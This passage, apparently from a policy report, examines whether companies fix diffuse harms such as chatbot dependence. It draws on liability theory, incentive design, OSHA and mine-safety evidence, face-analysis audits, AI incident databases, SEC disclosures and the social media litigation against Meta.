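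An alternative is proportional liability, under which the defendant pays each victim a share of the damages equal to the probability that it caused the injury. In the first factory example, 15 people would each receive a third of their damages, so the factory would pay the equivalent of five full cases. The encyclopedia entry *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) covers the arguments for this rule and for the all-or-nothing threshold. Proportional liability requires a credible estimate of how much the product raised the risk. Researchers don't have one for chatbots and loneliness, because loneliness may also lead people to use chatbots more.

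It is also hard to work out which of several companies caused a harm. Somebody who uses two chatbots and three social media apps may have a claim against any of them or none. This is even harder when an injury takes years to appear, because by then the person may have switched products and the company may have retired the model they used.

Many diffuse injuries are also too small to sue over, because a lawyer would cost more than the $50 a victim might recover. A class action can combine millions of small claims, but it works best when everyone suffered the same injury in the same way. A chatbot's effect on judgement or friendships probably varies a lot between users, which gives the company good grounds to argue that each case needs its own trial.

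Journalists, users and employees can blame a company without meeting a court's standard of proof, so the company can lose users and staff even when a lawsuit would fail.

### When the cost doesn't reach the product team

A harm can cost the company money without affecting the people who design the product. Polinsky and Shavell point out that when a corporation pays punitive damages, the burden often falls on shareholders and customers, and the employees responsible are no worse off. Employees are likely to care more about how their managers judge their work than about what the company pays in damages.

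Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. Suppose a worker has two equally tiring tasks, and the employer can measure only the first and pays a bonus for it. The worker gains from every hour moved from the second task to the first, and so ends up spending no time on the second. If the employer needs both tasks done, it may do best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus, even though it can measure the first task well and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus. This assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

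Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is paying teachers according to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Some teachers might also cheat, and Holmstrom and Milgrom mention one in South Carolina who gave pupils the answers to a statewide test in 1989.

A chatbot team that managers judge on engagement is in much the same position. The team can see every day how many people use the product and how many come back, but it can't easily see whether some of them are becoming dependent over a year. An engineer who spends a month studying dependence has a month less for raising engagement, so the research doesn't get done, even if everyone on the team wants it. The team is more likely to work on visible harms because it can count them. For example, a manager can set a target for how often the model gives a dangerous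 reply in a test about self-harm.

The chatbot case may be harder than the teaching one. Teaching to the test mainly takes time away from other things, whereas making a chatbot warmer and more flattering might raise both engagement and dependence. The team would then be increasing dependence, which isn't measured, by meeting its engagement target.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest weakening the incentive on the measured task, or giving the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. A separate safety team is an example of the second approach. This works only if the company can separate the tasks, but a single decision about how warmly a chatbot talks affects both engagement and dependence. A safety team that studies dependence but can't overrule the product team may document the problem without being able to fix it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result is a theoretical one about pay, so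 evidence is still needed on whether AI companies judge their teams this way.

### Information or pressure

Publicity can lead to a fix either because the company learns of a problem or because inaction would now hurt the company. If a newspaper reports that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Hindi, the developer might fix the fault because it hadn't known about it. If the developer already knew, the article makes a difference only because other people have read it too.

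A private report from researchers or regulators should be enough when a company only lacks information about a harm. If the company has no reason to act, the report has to be public, name the company and reach somebody who can penalize it.

#### Workplace safety

The best evidence for pressure comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces. From 2009, OSHA generally issued a press release to local newspapers and the trade press when an inspection led to penalties above $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. It didn't publicize this cutoff. A workplace fined just above the cutoff is probably much like one fined just below it, but is more likely to appear in the news. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) uses this difference to measure how the publicity affected other employers.

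A press release led to 73% fewer violations at later inspections of other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, but had no detectable effect on nearby workplaces in other sectors. In the three years after a penalty just above the cutoff, nearby workplaces in the same sector also had about 47% fewer inspections prompted by a death or by the hospitalisation of three or more workers, though these accidents are rare and the estimate is imprecise.

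Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. An earlier version of the paper, *Regulation by Shaming* (2017), put the number at 40 or more, but it left out workplaces that OSHA hadn't inspected and those further away. Because the comparison is sensitive to what it includes, the 73% figure is more reliable.

The 2017 version also tests why employers responded. Violations of the kinds described in the press releases fell no more than other violations, which suggests that managers weren't mainly learning which rules OSHA enforced most strictly. In areas with strong unions, a press release led to about four fewer violations per inspection, while in areas with weak unions it led to no improvement. Managers had equal access to the news in both, so the difference seems to come from pressure rather than information. Johnson's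 explanation is that bad publicity helps workers demand safer conditions if they have some bargaining power. However, areas with strong unions differ from other areas in many ways, so the union result is less certain than the main one.

Customers can apply pressure too. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after an OSHA press release described its safety violations.

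OSHA issued press releases after its inspectors had found a violation, identified the employer and set a fine. In terms of the cost model, the inspectors had already noticed the harm and attributed it, and the publicity raised the penalty. Nobody inspects for dependence on chatbots in this way, so a regulator would have much less to announce.

#### Mines

A study of American mines comes close to holding information constant. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, made mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission include their safety records in their financial reports. The mine safety regulator already published the same records on its website. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to do this with mines whose owners didn't. According to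 Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%, while productivity fell by 0.9%.

Investors seem to have noticed the records more once they were in financial reports. The study found that the median share-price reaction to a citation was 1.4 percentage points worse when the company also reported it to the SEC. But *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures*, a study of coal-mining firms, found no market reaction to these disclosures, so injuries may have fallen for some reason other than investors' reactions. Perhaps senior executives read the records carefully for the first time because they now had to put them in a document that investors could sue over. That would be an information effect, even though the records were already public.

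Financial reporting is also of limited use against diffuse harms, because companies have to report only what matters to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues found that AI companies' filings rarely mention harms to society as a whole.

Pressure to improve safety can also be expensive. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* examined how mining disasters affected other mines in the same state. In the second year after a disaster, accident rates at those mines fell by between 18% and 80%, but productivity fell by 11%. By standard estimates of the value of lives and injuries, the lost output cost about two and a half times as much as the safety improvement was worth.

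#### Face analysis

The third case is from AI itself, though the technology is now old. In 2017 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Their audit, Gender Shades, found that products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and publicly named the companies the following February.

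*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. The gap between Microsoft's highest and lowest group error rates had shrunk from 20.8 points to 1.5. The researchers hadn't given the companies the test photographs, but the published audit contained enough information to recreate the set, so the companies may have tuned their software to this test. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, misclassified 31% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men.

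The original harm was diffuse, a difference in error rates that a person misclassified by the software could not have detected. The researchers tied it to a date and three named products without waiting for a victim to come forward, and the companies reduced it within months. This counts against the strong claim that companies leave diffuse harms alone. But this harm was unusually convenient to address, because a single test could measure it, attribution was certain, and fixing it made the product better for customers.

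The case doesn't show whether the audited companies responded to the information, the pressure, or both. The audit revealed a fault they may never have measured, and it also embarrassed them. Amazon and Kairos had no published results for their own products and avoided the embarrassment, and either difference could explain why they lagged. They may also have improved, but nobody had tested them in 2017, so there is no earlier result to compare.

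The improvement was also narrow. A US government study later tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict something like this, because the audit had drawn attention only to the one task it measured.

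### What the cost model leaves out

People who work on safety at AI companies might reasonably object that they don't decide what to fix only by what a harm would cost the company. Engineers and doctors follow professional standards without first estimating the chance of a lawsuit. Staff often learn of a harm before outsiders do, and can argue for a fix without pressure from journalists. Executives can also act on dangers they foresee, as several labs did when they built safeguards against biological misuse before any public disaster.

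Some of this still fits the model. If a company gives in to its staff because it fears they will leave, the potential loss of staff is part of the penalty. If it expects researchers to be able to measure dependence in five years, it may act now to avoid a lawsuit later. But with broad enough definitions of "reputation" and "future risk", the model can explain every fix and so predicts nothing. A fair test would use costs that someone could have estimated before the company acted.

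The clearest evidence against the model would be a company spending a lot of money, or giving up revenue, to fix a harm that outsiders hadn't noticed and couldn't have sued over. If this happens often, the model underestimates how many diffuse harms get fixed.

Good motives don't guarantee a fix. Kairos responded publicly to the face analysis audit even though the audit hadn't named it, and its founder spoke of a personal connection to the problem as a member of a minority. Six months later, its software still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women.

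If professional norms matter a great deal, heavier penalties could also backfire. A company that studies dependence among its own users creates evidence that a plaintiff could use against it. Heavier penalties give it more reason not to run the study, and its staff can't press for a fix to a problem that nobody has measured. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring every company to take the same measurements, so that no company could protect itself by choosing not to measure.

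## Which AI harms are recorded, disclosed and answered

Much of the evidence on which harms AI systems have caused comes from three public collections: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. All three depend heavily on the news, so a harm that no journalist has reported as an event probably won't appear in any of them. They therefore contain few diffuse harms, however common those harms are.

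### From news story to database entry

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether it describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five things for them to check: whether there was a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether the system helped cause the event, whether it did harm or nearly did, and whether the evidence is adequate. Reports of a general risk or trend don't qualify because they don't describe a specific event.

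The AI Incident Database classes studies that report a pattern without identifying particular cases as "issues", its category for harms that have "yet to occur or be detected". That definition fits a security flaw nobody has exploited better than a harm that is already affecting many people. The database gives the example of an article on the risks deepfakes pose to internet relationships, which didn't count as an incident because "We lack a specific example."

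AIAAIC also relies on the public to submit alleged incidents, which its staff then filter, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025).

The OECD has automated the process. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups that concern AI into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. The monitor keeps adding articles to an event for up to four days. This works for a sudden event such as a car crash, but not for a gradual harm such as growing dependence on chatbots, which has no start date.

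The OECD's definition of an incident includes many diffuse harms, because it covers any "event, circumstance or series of events" in which AI directly or indirectly harms people's health, rights or communities. These harms are missing from the OECD's incident monitor because of how it collects cases. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would help it capture harms that somebody has already investigated.

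The AI Incident Database includes some diffuse harms. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry on YouTube, which reportedly recommended more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result. It isn't clear that any one viewer was harmed. Another entry covers the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families. The editors couldn't say exactly when that harm began or ended, or whether to record one incident or one for each family. In both cases, somebody had already traced the harm to a particular system. Paeth and colleagues consider harms to society among the most pressing to identify, and also the hardest to analyse and compare.

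The number of entries also depends on what the editors choose to research. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026. Many came from Kosovo, because Atherton searched the local press there for older cases. Only 11 concerned chatbots and self-harm, violence or personal relationships, and most of those involved a particular attack, death or suicide attempt. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harms occur.

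### What the press covers and the databases leave out

The study of 1,331 child-related incidents has the same biases, since 1,143 of its cases came from the OECD monitor. The most common harms to individual children were sexualisation, with 316 cases, and sexual exploitation, with 131. Jiao and colleagues caution that this ranking reflects what gets reported. They think the record undercounts dependence and subtle persuasion, which build up in private and rarely produce a reportable event. They infer this from how reporting works, as they had no separate count of dependence to show how many cases were missing.

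Their own data suggest that some dependence is visible. Addiction or compulsive use was the most common psychological harm, with 79 cases, and in 146 cases the main failure was over-reliance or a misleadingly human-like design. But the coding hides some dependence. The death of a 14-year-old after months of attachment to a Character.AI persona is coded as a loss of life, and his attachment appears only in the description of what went wrong.

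Epistemic degradation, a decline in the quality of what people believe or in their ability to check it, was recorded even less often. The researchers had a code for the erosion of trust in public information but never used it. They could give each incident only one code for harm to society, so they may have chosen more obvious harms instead.

Journalists write about diffuse AI harms quite often. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries that mentioned negative effects of AI. About half covered risks to society, such as job losses and political manipulation. About 14% covered cognitive risks, which include over-reliance and effects on mental health, compared with 8% for unsafe content, such as child abuse material and instructions for weapons. Under 2% covered environmental risks.

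These figures are approximate because a language model did most of the sorting. The model was unreliable on six of the twelve categories, so Allaham and colleagues reported only the other six. The latest articles are from October 2024, before the Raine lawsuit, and many discuss what AI might do rather than what it has done.

Still, they suggest that newspapers cover many diffuse harms that never enter the database. An article about whether people trust chatbots too much, for example, contains no incident for an editor to record. More articles like it would draw more attention to the problem without raising the incident count.

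### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have to report only what matters to investors, so a harm to other people should appear in their filings only if it might cost the company money. The filings are therefore a rough guide to which harms companies expect to pay for, and this expectation is central to the expected-cost model.

Allmendinger and colleagues compared these filings with the incident record. They used language models to sort 9,001 incidents from the three collections and 18,229 filings from 328 companies into the same 24 types of risk. The main model's labels closely matched a human's on the samples they checked. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event, so the researchers could check whether it had mentioned that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next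 filing.

In half of the 1,901 cases, the company did not mention the risk either beforehand or afterward. The test was lenient because a general warning about the same type of risk counted as disclosure.

Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors, false information and security holes, but for only 2% of "social system harms", meaning disinformation, surveillance, damage to the supply of public information, and concentration of power. For example, in November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, disclosed the first type of risk in its filings but not the second.

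Disclosure has improved a great deal, except for social system harms:

| Kind of harm | Share undisclosed, earlier | Share undisclosed, since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 61% (2016–19) | 19% |
| Discrimination and toxic content affecting groups | 85% (before 2024) | 3% |
| Social system harms | 99% (before 2024) | 96% |

The middle row matters for the strong claim because discrimination can be diffuse. People may never find out that an algorithm treats them slightly worse than others, yet companies now nearly always disclose this type of risk. Allmendinger and colleagues can't say what caused the change because ChatGPT's release and several new AI rules came close together.

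#### Two checks on the result

A company that lists many AI risks will match more incidents of every kind by chance. To account for this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year, and repeated this 1,000 times. In the shuffled data, companies seemed to have disclosed the risk before the incident for 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms. The real figures were 62% and 1%, which are lower than 67% and 2% because they leave out risks that companies disclosed only afterwards. So companies disclosed system failures a little more often than chance would predict, and social system harms far less often.

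The gap in prior disclosure between system failures and social system harms also appears within companies, so it isn't due only to some companies disclosing more than others. Among the 13 companies that had incidents of both kinds, the gap was 52 percentage points, compared with 61 across all companies. Alphabet had previously disclosed the risk for 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms. The figures were 60% and none for Microsoft, and 61% and 4% for Meta.

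#### Visibility or cost?

Social system harms are not the same as diffuse harms, so this does not prove that companies ignore diffuse harms. Every case in the study was already in an incident database. The Turkish outlets were identifiable victims of a named product, and the harm had an approximate date. Only 37% of the social system harms affected society as a whole, and companies failed to disclose nearly all social system harms, whoever the victims were.

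Cost explains this better than visibility does, and the fraud incidents support the same explanation. Companies didn't disclose 42% of them, although many had obvious victims, such as people who lost money to deepfake advertisements on Facebook. US law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post, so the company seldom has to cover the victims' losses. However, the researchers had no data on costs. Some harms may have cost a company money that it didn't disclose, and others may have been too small to matter to investors in a company as large as Alphabet.

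#### Disclosure isn't repair

None of these figures measures whether anyone fixed the harm. A company can warn investors about the same danger for years whether or not it changes its product.

Companies rarely revise their filings to address individual incidents. Where a company had already disclosed the risk and kept doing so, it left the passage unchanged in 45% of cases and made only general edits in another 44%. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents, about 1%, led to a revision that mentioned the particular technology, product or harm involved. After a fatal crash, for example, Tesla named its Full Self-Driving feature in its July 2022 filing.

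The 1% figure is not the share of harms that companies fix. The robotaxi company Cruise, for example, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute this and similar fixes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press rather than to disclosure.

The study also leaves out companies that weren't registered with the SEC, and 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involved no registered company. The most important omission is OpenAI, which makes the most widely discussed chatbot in this debate and had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

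### Does a known culprit make a response more likely?

Among the 962 incidents that Richards and colleagues reviewed, those with no known culprit were the most likely to have a recorded response. This seems to contradict the attribution claim, which holds that a company is more likely to act when outsiders can trace a harm to it.

Most of that difference may come from how editors tagged responses. The database defined a response as an official public statement from an organisation allegedly responsible for the system. Richards and colleagues read the 163 reports that editors had tagged as responses and found that only five met this definition. Many of the others recorded outsiders' reactions.

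An unknown developer can't issue an official statement, so if the editors had kept to their definition, incidents with no known developer would have had no responses. The data would then have appeared to support the attribution claim. Neither way of tagging tests whether attribution leads companies to fix problems.

Timing may have exaggerated the difference too. Editors began tagging responses in 2023, so responses to older kinds of incident were probably less likely to be tagged than responses to deepfakes. The incidents with the most tagged responses also had unusually many reports attached, and the number of reports depends partly on how long one contributor keeps searching.

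The deepfake cases are better evidence about public demand. In October 2023 a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that AI-generated nude images of female students had been circulating. The police never recovered the images. Parents organised meetings, and a 14-year-old student and her mother lobbied in Washington. New Jersey promised to draft a law against making and sharing such images, and two members of Congress reintroduced a federal bill. These were still promises and proposals at the time of the study, so they don't count as mitigation. Legislators focused on punishing the people who made the images and paid little attention to the platforms that let people share them anonymously.

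The victims in the Westfield case were identifiable, and everyone could see that somebody had acted deliberately, even if nobody knew who. In Deborah Stone's terms, people could tell a story of intent about it. Growing dependence on chatbots has neither identifiable victims nor an obvious deliberate act, so Westfield doesn't show that people will mobilise over a diffuse harm like this.

Other cases count against a simple version of the attribution claim. Police forces and other public bodies harmed people in ways that were easy to trace, including wrongful arrests, yet these incidents had almost no tagged responses. The exception was in Detroit, where police changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. Among incidents in which an organisation harmed users of a system it had both built and deployed, only seven had a tagged response. In three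 of those, authorities held the company to account, in some cases under existing trade or data law. In the other four, the company mostly just issued a statement or temporarily turned off a feature.

Attribution alone doesn't seem to achieve much. It matters more when somebody can use it to impose a penalty, as one would expect if its effect depends on the probability of attribution multiplied by the size of the penalty.

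Atherton and McGregor now define a response as a concrete action taken because of an incident, such as correcting the system, compensating victims or regulating. If editors also record who acted, researchers could compare what companies did with what others demanded of them.

### What the law requires companies to report

Databases can include only what somebody has made public. A legal duty to report could require companies to disclose evidence they keep to themselves, but how much it covers depends on what the law counts as an incident.

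According to Allmendinger and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report "serious incidents" to national regulators, but the public can't see the reports. Paeth and colleagues say the Act defines these incidents in terms of harm to people, rights, property or the environment. The reference to rights could cover some diffuse harms. For example, a hiring system that rejects women slightly too often may violate the rights of thousands of applicants, none of whom could detect the bias from her own rejection.

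Dependence is harder to classify. It can gradually leave people more isolated or less able to reason for themselves, but that doesn't obviously violate a right, so a regulator would probably have to treat it as harm to health. The company would then have to decide when a slow decline became a serious incident.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is narrower still. It was designed for catastrophes, so its thresholds for a single incident are high, such as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. A harm spread over a million users can't meet these thresholds, and neither can most visible harms. A chatbot-linked suicide, for example, has a date, a victim and a named product, but one death falls far short of that number of casualties.

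Two other laws differ in what must be reported. A Chinese regulation of August 2023, which Wei and Heim count as a reporting mandate, requires AI services to report "illegal content" to the government and to give users a way to report problems. That could catch one dangerous reply, but not hundreds of unobjectionable ones that together leave someone dependent. A 2024 Colorado law, mentioned by Paeth and colleagues, requires developers and deployers to report algorithmic discrimination. Discrimination often shows up only as a pattern across many decisions, so legislators can write a reporting duty for something other than a single event. To do so, they need a reasonably clear definition of the harm, and there is no agreed definition of dependence.

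Older industries offer a way to find diffuse harms without relying on the company. Pesticides can injure farm workers, neighbours and consumers far from the manufacturer. Wei and Heim describe a reporting network for these injuries that includes workers, doctors, hospitals, laboratories, poison control centres and most US states. A doctor who sees one unexplained illness can't show that a pesticide caused it, but many reports of similar illnesses may reveal a pattern.

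Therapists, teachers and relatives could report suspected dependence on chatbots in the same way. Wei and Heim warn against using one reporting system both to learn from failures and to punish them, because the threat of a fine discourages people from reporting voluntarily. Reports from third parties would partly avoid this problem, since a therapist would not be fined for the failures they report. But a regulator could learn little from a thousand reports of dependence unless it also knew how many people use chatbots heavily without harm. To find out, it would need regular surveys or the companies' usage data, in addition to a system for receiving reports.

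## How social media companies chose which harms to fix

Social media companies have been deciding which harms to fix for about two decades, and leaks and lawsuits have revealed a good deal about how they decide. Their effect on teenagers' mental health is one of those harms, and it is about as diffuse as growing dependence on chatbots. It cost the companies very little for years, but in 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay at least $12 billion over it.

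### How a trust-and-safety team ranks its work

A large platform gets far more complaints than its staff can read, so its trust-and-safety team has to decide which to look at first. Most of the work starts when a user reports a post, and software or a moderator checks it against the rules. Reports are a good way to find posts that upset people, but users don't report a feed for keeping them up late.

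Teams also sort problems into severity tiers, with child sexual abuse and threats to life near the top and spam near the bottom. In November 2020 Facebook told reporters that its software ordered the moderators' queue by how severe a post was, how fast it was spreading and how likely it was to break the rules. A harm that builds up over thousands of posts never reaches the front of this queue if no single post breaks a rule.

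To find what user reports miss, teams estimate prevalence, the share of all views that are of rule-breaking content. They label a random sample of views, and if 50 out of 100,000 are of content that breaks the rule on bullying, the prevalence of bullying is 0.05%. Facebook's published estimate for hate speech fell from about 0.10% of views in the third quarter of 2020 to 0.03% a year later. This is some evidence against the claim that companies ignore diffuse harms, although Facebook defined hate speech and produced the estimate itself.

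A low prevalence can still mean that most people encounter the problem. Instagram put bullying at 0.05% to 0.06% of views in late 2021. At that rate, a teenager who saw 300 posts a day would come across about one bullying post a week on average. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who returned as a consultant, helped run a 2021 survey that asked users about their experiences, so it could measure how many people were affected, which a count of rule-breaking views could not. About 13% of those aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous week.

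When a journalist or politician asks about a particular post, communications staff pass it to a specialist team, who may deal with it within hours, ahead of other cases. Trust-and-safety staff call this an escalation. Escalation is a reasonable way to catch serious mistakes, but it only works for harms that an outsider can link to.

Launch reviews, in which staff check a new feature for risks before its release, are a better opportunity to prevent a diffuse harm. But reviewers can rarely estimate the harm as precisely as the product team can estimate the gain in engagement. According to an internal note from April 2020, reported by the Wall Street Journal in 2021, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was unwilling to extend a change meant to curb false and divisive posts if it materially reduced the company's main measure of engagement. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict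 this trade-off.

### Public shocks and exceptions

In *Public Platforms*, Ananny and Gillespie describe how platforms tend to respond to "public shocks", incidents that attract widespread criticism, call a platform's basic workings into question and challenge its owners to behave differently. If critics press hard enough, the platform may make an exception to its normal practice, usually under narrow conditions.

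Their main example is the taxi app Uber. In late October 2012 Hurricane Sandy closed the New York subway, and Uber's pricing algorithm raised fares in response to the extra demand, reportedly more than doubling them in many cases. Users and journalists accused the company of price gouging. Uber dropped the increase and paid drivers twice their normal fee for about a day, at a reported cost of $100,000. In July 2014 it agreed with New York's attorney general to cap fares in emergencies, and it extended the cap across the United States but not abroad. That December a gunman took hostages in Sydney, and fares rose to as much as four times the usual price as people tried to leave the area. Uber apologised and offered refunds.

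Uber had fixed the case that Americans had complained about and left the algorithm unchanged elsewhere. Ananny and Gillespie think such exceptions can protect the underlying practice, because people arguing about prices in a hurricane take ordinary surge pricing for granted. The company also decides when the exception applies and can quietly drop it later. When a blizzard threatened New York, Uber said it would use the cap only if the state declared an emergency.

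Personalised products make this worse. Each user sees a different feed, so nobody can easily tell how common a problem is. People focus their outrage on one incident that they treat as representative, and the outrage fades once the platform responds to that incident.

But Ananny and Gillespie also point out that platforms constantly adjust their products in response to complaints, and that a shock is a complaint they failed to anticipate. If that's right, a list of scandals followed by fixes will make companies look more reactive than they are, because it leaves out the harms they dealt with before the public noticed.

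### Does bad press change the rules?

In *How Negative Media Coverage Impacts Platform Governance* (2024), Marchal, Hoes and colleagues tested the link between publicity and action on a much larger set of cases. They collected 19,560 articles about Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, published by 26 British and American news outlets between 2005 and 2021. Software they trained identified about a third of these as critical of the companies. They compared this coverage with 252 changes to the platforms' terms of service, privacy policies and community guidelines, of which Facebook made 126, Twitter 90 and YouTube 36.

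Because each platform changed its rules many times, the researchers used a recurrent-event model, which restarts the clock after every change. The model estimates the "hazard" of the next change, meaning how likely a platform is to change its rules at a given moment if it hasn't done so since the last change. The researchers added up negative coverage between changes, reset the total to zero after each one, and delayed the coverage measures by a week because companies need time to react.

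Each extra unit of accumulated negative coverage was associated with a 6% higher hazard of a policy change. The increases compound, so ten extra units would raise the hazard by about 79%. Most of the effect came in the first three months after the previous policy change, and it had disappeared by about 32 weeks. The effect did not clearly vary with the companies' profits.

Unexpectedly, each extra unit of regulatory pressure was associated with a 13% lower hazard of a policy change. Perhaps companies under investigation wait to see what regulators will demand, or their lawyers worry that a new policy would look like an admission of fault. The result may also be an artifact of the measure, which counted news articles about regulatory action rather than the action itself. Those articles overlap with general bad press, so the model may not separate the two effects well.

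The study is observational. It tested whether policy changes were causing the bad press and found no sign of this, but something else could have caused both. More importantly for this question, it didn't examine what the changes said or achieved. If a company responded to a privacy scandal by rewording its rule on nudity, that would count as much as a real improvement in privacy. Some of the 252 changes may not have reduced any harm. A platform can also make its feed more or less compulsive without changing its published rules, so the study provides little evidence about harms that come from design.

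### What the companies knew

#### Fake support for politicians

Sophie Zhang worked on fake engagement, such as likes from fake accounts, as a data scientist at Facebook from 2018 to 2020. She found politicians around the world using it to seem more popular or to harass opponents. Zhang said that Facebook chose which cases to pursue largely by how much bad press they might cause. She made this claim in a farewell memo, which BuzzFeed News reported in September 2020, and in interviews with the Guardian the following April.

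The Guardian saw internal documents on more than 30 cases of manipulation in 25 countries. Facebook had acted quickly on cases affecting the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Poland, and slowly or not at all in countries such as Afghanistan, Iraq and Mongolia. After Zhang reported a network promoting the president of Honduras, Facebook took nearly a year to remove it. A network in Azerbaijan that harassed the opposition lasted more than a year.

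This comparison nearly isolates the effect of visibility. Staff had found all of these cases, which were similar in kind, so ignorance and technical difficulty explain little of the difference. But Facebook also earns more money and faces more political risk in some countries than in others. Zhang was a fairly junior employee whom the company had fired, and Facebook said it fundamentally disagreed with her description of its priorities.

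#### Teenagers on Instagram

Facebook had been studying Instagram's effect on teenagers for several years before the public heard about it. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published findings from documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former product manager. According to one internal presentation, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that the research was never meant to establish causes. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems on one slide, including loneliness and anxiety, more girls with the problem said Instagram helped than said it made things worse.

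The leak also helps explain how the company chose its fixes. Instagram had tested hiding the number of likes on posts because teenagers said the counts made them anxious. The test found no improvement in overall well-being. Executives still told Zuckerberg that the press and parents would see the change as a sign that Instagram cared about its users, and in May 2021 Instagram let people hide the counts. Publicity, or the hope of it, seems to have led the company to adopt a fix that it had reason to think wouldn't work.

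Within two weeks of the leak, Instagram paused its plans for a children's version of the app. In December 2021, the day before its head testified to the Senate, it launched reminders to take a break. It added parental supervision tools in 2022, and in September 2024 it began moving teenagers into accounts with stricter default settings. The timing suggests the leak mattered, since the company had held much of the research for a year or more. But when Béjar and several advocacy groups tested 47 of Instagram's teen safety features in 2025, they judged 30 to be ineffective or no longer available. Meta disputed their findings.

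The leak publicised one indicator of harm, but it may also have made Meta more reluctant to do research that would produce others. In 2025 current and former employees told Congress that after 2021 Meta's lawyers had begun to screen and sometimes block research on young people's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on such subjects since 2022.

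### How a diffuse harm became expensive

The leak led a bipartisan group of state attorneys general to investigate, according to an Associated Press report in The Journal, a Colorado newspaper. In 2023 dozens of states sued Meta. Thousands of families and school districts also sued Meta and other platforms. The law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts had long been the main obstacle to such cases. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs got around this law by suing over product design instead of content.

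Plaintiffs still had to show that the platforms had caused the harm. The first test case to succeed did this in the traditional way, with one identifiable victim. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman, known only as Kaley, who had used social media compulsively since early childhood. Half of the award was punitive, and Meta owed 70% of the total and YouTube the rest, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Meta responded that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", as Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports. In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports that Meta appealed the following month.

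Six million dollars is trivial for Meta, but the verdict gave some idea of what the other claims might be worth. There were more than 3,000 personal injury claims against the platforms, and if each had won as much, they would have totaled $18 billion. Many of those claims are probably weaker than Kaley's, but the companies have since settled several cases. Meta settled with a Kentucky school district in May, after YouTube, Snap and TikTok had done so. Roughly 1,200 districts were suing, according to Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026). In the second Los Angeles test case, Meta settled during jury selection, and Snap settled on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

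#### Suing without a victim

State governments didn't need to prove that Instagram had injured any particular teenager. In New Mexico, the jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million in total, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Fining a company for each violation can make even a diffuse harm expensive, because the total grows with the number of people affected.

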